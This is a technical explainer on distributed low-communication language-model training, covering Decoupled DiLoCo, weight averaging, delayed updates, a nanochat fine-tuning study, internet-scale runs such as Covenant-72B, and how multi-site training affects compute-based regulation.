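In April 2026, Google published results for a language model with 5 billion weights that eight workers had trained on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for a data-parallel model trained on the same number of tokens. The training method, Decoupled DiLoCo, keeps DiLoCo's inner and outer optimizers but changes both when the workers synchronize and how their updates are combined, and both changes affect what the result implies about averaging.

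### Averaging one fragment at a time

DiLoCo's workers exchange the whole model at once, so they need a fast connection briefly and then leave it idle for hundreds of steps. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread out this exchange in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each, synchronized the fragments at different times, and let the workers keep training while a fragment was in transit. With two workers, this gave quality similar to data-parallel training while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

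Decoupled DiLoCo splits the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, so each fragment synchronizes every 24 steps, about 20 times as often as in the original DiLoCo. A central program merges the workers' versions of the fragment, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back about two steps later. Each worker then replaces its own version with the result.

The workers therefore never all hold the same weights, but they stay close together. Suppose each step adds S to their mean squared distance from their average, spread evenly over the fragments. Just before a synchronization, the fragments have been apart for 1, 2, …, 24 steps, and the total is

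(S/24) × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 12.5S.

The original DiLoCo fully averages its workers every 500 steps, so their squared distance from the average reaches 500S, and they get about six times as far from it as Decoupled DiLoCo's workers do. Decoupled DiLoCo's good results therefore provide little evidence about whether averaging works after hundreds of separate steps.

After each synchronization, a worker holds one fragment from the shared model and 23 from its own training. This mixture can be worse than either the shared model or the worker's own, as the two-weight example of layer-wise averaging showed. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares three ways of dividing a model with 2 billion weights into fragments. The model scored 55.3 on text with fragments made of whole layers, and 55.4 and 54.4 with two schemes that split layers apart. Mixing fragments did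 no obvious harm in these runs, perhaps because 24 steps are too few for them to become incompatible.

### Averaging lengths and directions separately

The Google team found that the workers' pseudo-gradients were almost perpendicular to each other. The earlier model of common and random movement predicts this for short rounds. The ratio that gave a cosine similarity of 0.5 at H = 500 gives only 0.05 at H = 24.

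The average of k perpendicular updates is shorter than a typical single update by a factor of about √k, as with the clustered text in the first DiLoCo experiments, so the outer learning rate would have to change with the number of workers. The team's remedy, Radial-Directional Averaging, averages the directions of the updates, rescales the result to length 1, and multiplies it by the updates' average length. The merged update is then as long as a typical worker's, regardless of the number of workers.

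This moves the shared model well past the workers' average. In the earlier example of two workers that move at right angles, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average has a loss of 0.25. Radial-Directional Averaging gives (0.71, 0.71), which is not a mixture of the two workers, and its loss is 0.09. The further point is good in this example because the workers' average had not moved far enough. As with IsoLoCo, the common-basin argument does not explain why it is good.

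With 16 workers and a 2-billion-weight model, using the method everywhere except the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight workers, the text score rose by 0.3 points and the vision score by 3.4. Plain averaging with a higher outer learning rate might have achieved some of these gains.

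### Quality compared with data-parallel training

The next table compares data-parallel training with Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers. The scores are averages over seven text and seven vision benchmarks.

| Model and training tokens | Data-parallel, text | Decoupled, text | Data-parallel, vision | Decoupled, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
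| 2 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 billion weights, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 5 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens, simulated failures | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |

Simulated hardware failures changed the data-parallel text score by 0.4 points, so the 0.3-point gap between Decoupled DiLoCo and data-parallel training at 5 billion weights could easily be noise. At 2 billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo trailed data-parallel training on the smallest token budget and led on the largest. The 5-billion-weight run used 200 tokens per weight, ten times the common rule of 20, which made the data-parallel baseline easier to match, as in the original DiLoCo experiments. But Decoupled DiLoCo also matched data-parallel training on the benchmarks with 9 billion weights and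 141 billion tokens, about 16 per weight, which is better evidence that surplus text does not explain the whole result.

Another experiment shows how much averaging contributes. The team trained on two generations of chips, with the slowest workers well behind the fastest. When the central program waited for all eight workers, the 2-billion-weight model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision. When it merged whatever had arrived, often only one worker's fragment, the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Letting it wait up to one step brought them back to 55.3 and 37.0. Merging one worker at a time avoids mixing workers that might be in different basins, but it gave the worst model, probably because it removes less noise.

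### Updates that arrive late

A slow worker, or one with a slow connection, delivers its pseudo-gradient after the shared model has changed. Applying this outdated update can make the model overshoot, even inside a single basin. Suppose one weight is 1 above its best value, and each outer step subtracts half of the error from four rounds earlier. The first five steps each subtract 0.5, because they all use the error measured before the weight began to move, so the error goes from 1 to −1.5.

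Momentum makes this worse, because it keeps applying old updates. For a quadratic loss, one can calculate how large a step the outer optimizer can take without diverging. Let a be the outer learning rate times the fraction of the error that the workers remove in one round. Training is stable as long as a stays below these limits:

| Delay in rounds | Limit without momentum | Limit with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 |
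|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.008 |

DiLoCo's outer learning rate is 0.7, so a is at most 0.7 when the workers don't overshoot, and training is stable if updates arrive on time. If they arrive eight rounds late, training diverges in any direction where the workers remove more than about 2% of the error per round.

Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, observed this kind of failure in language models. They delayed each worker's pseudo-gradients by a fixed number of rounds, using two to four workers and H = 8. With the standard Nesterov optimizer, a model with 1 billion weights reached a loss of 9.70 without delay. With a delay of eight rounds, the loss rose to 241, far above the 10.83 that a model gets by treating all tokens as equally likely. Removing momentum prevented divergence at every learning rate they tried, and the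 lowest loss was 7.56, at an outer learning rate of 0.1. This fits the quadratic calculation, where a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum is stable at that delay.

Shah and Sun's own optimizer shrinks each update according to its age and then applies Adam. After tuning, it reached a loss of 7.20, slightly better than the momentum-free version. All these losses are poor for a language model because the runs lasted only 1,200 inner steps, which covers only the start of training. The delays were also much longer than the two steps a fragment normally takes in Decoupled DiLoCo. Still, the experiments show that a run can collapse because its outer optimizer handles delay badly, so a collapse alone is not evidence that workers left a common basin.

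### A chatbot that got worse after fine-tuning

A good pretraining score doesn't guarantee that a model will respond well to later training. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* with nanochat, a compact open-source program for every stage of building a small chatbot. They pretrained a model with 550 million weights on eight workers with H = 100, then trained it on conversations and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers, using H = 30. In another run, they pretrained with DiLoCo but used data-parallel training for the later stages.

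| Score | Data-parallel throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then data-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (CORE) | 0.2065 | 0.1788 | same base model |
| Combined chat score after fine-tuning | 0.1190 | 0.0157 | 0.0140 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

The last two tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would score near 25%. Returning to data-parallel training did not help, which suggests that the damage happened during pretraining.

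Acker and colleagues blame "representation drift", in which the workers' internal representations diverge during local training, so that the averaged model predicts the next token adequately but has incoherent representations. They present this as a discovery in their summary, but in their discussion they list it among several hypotheses. They did not test it, though they could have compared the workers' internal representations just before averaging, or the averaged model's loss with the workers' losses. Each synchronization also resets the workers, so drift would have to cause the damage through separations of 100 steps each.

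A simpler explanation is the pretraining loss, which was 0.15 to 0.20 higher with DiLoCo. That is three to four times the gap that Charles and colleagues measured for a well-tuned model of the same size with eight workers and H = 30. The data and the round length differed, but a gap this large suggests that the settings were poor or that the code had an error. A weaker base model may also learn less from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a data-parallel model that had stopped at the same pretraining loss would separate this effect from drift.

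The Google team replied to this study by fine-tuning their 5-billion-weight models with one shared recipe:

| Pretraining method | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Multilingual (GMMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

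They conclude that DiLoCo has to match data-parallel training during pretraining, because later training doesn't close a gap. The averaged models were not generally worse, and were better at mathematics, but the size of that lead is uncertain because the two Decoupled runs' mathematics scores differ by 6.7 points. Both runs scored about 3 points lower on the knowledge test, which may be a real shortfall. The reply shows that averaging doesn't necessarily ruin a model for fine-tuning. It doesn't identify what went wrong with nanochat, because the models, data and round lengths all differed.

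### Runs over the internet

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they say was the largest training run over the internet as of March 2026. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with at least eight high-end chips per worker could take part. At least 70 different participants did so over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 workers and a maximum of 20 contributing to each round. Each round had 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes, plus 70 seconds of communication.

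Earlier, INTELLECT-1 had used DiLoCo with rounds of 100 steps. The table compares the two with models trained in single clusters.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Workers | H | General knowledge (MMLU) | Commonsense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | 100 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, single cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | – | – | 41.7 | 76.2 |
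| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | 30 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2, single cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | – | – | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, single cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | – | – | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as the two single-cluster models of similar size, after training on fewer tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models used different data and training recipes. Better data could hide a loss in quality from averaging. Covenant-72B has no data-parallel run of the same model on the same text to compare against, as Google's 5-billion-weight model does.

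Covenant-72B also responded well to fine-tuning, unlike the nanochat model. After fine-tuning on about 15 billion tokens of conversations and other examples, it scored 64.7 on following instructions, compared with 45.5 for K2's chat version. It scored lower than K2 on grade-school mathematics, 63.9 to 79.0.

The outer optimizer for most of this run was plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, so without compression the shared model would have been the exact average of the workers' weights. But each worker sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in its pseudo-gradient, rounded to 2 bits, so the shared model was not quite the average here either. Even if 20 workers chose different positions, at least two thirds of the weights would not change in that round. Each worker stored the part it had not sent and added 95% of it to its next update. Late in training, when the loss stopped improving,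 Lidin and colleagues lowered the outer learning rate to 0.65, which helped.

A validating program also chose which workers' updates to include by applying a worker's update to the shared model and measuring the change in loss on small batches. About 24 workers submitted updates in an average round, and roughly 30% of the updates were left out. The program also rescaled the updates so that no single worker could dominate. Success under these conditions doesn't show that the average of any 20 workers would have been good.

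Other large runs offer less evidence about averaging. Psyche Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, was trained with an optimizer that requires communication at every step, so its workers never trained independently. *Agora* (2026) describes the training of a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 internet-connected machines, mostly with consumer chips, but that run split the model across the machines, which continually exchanged intermediate results.

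In Gensyn's *NoLoCo*, each copy of the model averages its weights with one random partner after a short block of local steps, and an extra term in the outer optimizer pulls the copies together. Gensyn trained models with 125 million to 6.8 billion weights using up to 1,000 copies, far more than in the other runs, and reports the same validation loss as data-parallel training. However, the method also sends training examples through parts of different copies, so the copies share gradients as well as weights, and the result can't be credited to averaging alone.

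The Google team also placed eight workers in four regions of the United States and trained a model with 12 billion weights at about the same speed as at a single site. Data-parallel training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. They report only the speed of this run, not the quality of the model.

Together, these runs are good evidence that averaging can produce a usable model with tens of billions of weights after thousands of rounds. They don't show where the workers were in the loss landscape, because nobody published the loss at mixtures of their weights. Covenant's validating program already computed the loss after applying individual updates, and could have done the same for the updates' plain average and other mixtures.

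### Oversight of training at many sites

Training without one large site makes it harder to oversee AI by looking for large concentrations of chips, but it doesn't affect rules based on the total amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the chips were. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³, a twentieth of that threshold. Each of its workers could be as small as eight chips, so an inspector searching for large data centres would miss them. The largest runs are harder to hide. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that such clusters are outgrowing single data centres, but 100,000 chips divided equally among eight sites still leaves 12,500 at each. Regulators could find those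 sites, but would then need to recognize that they belong to one run. Open runs also make it less clear who is responsible for the model, because dozens of participants contribute. Covenant's developers still prepared the data and designed the selection of updates, so a regulator could identify them as the organizer and ask them for records.
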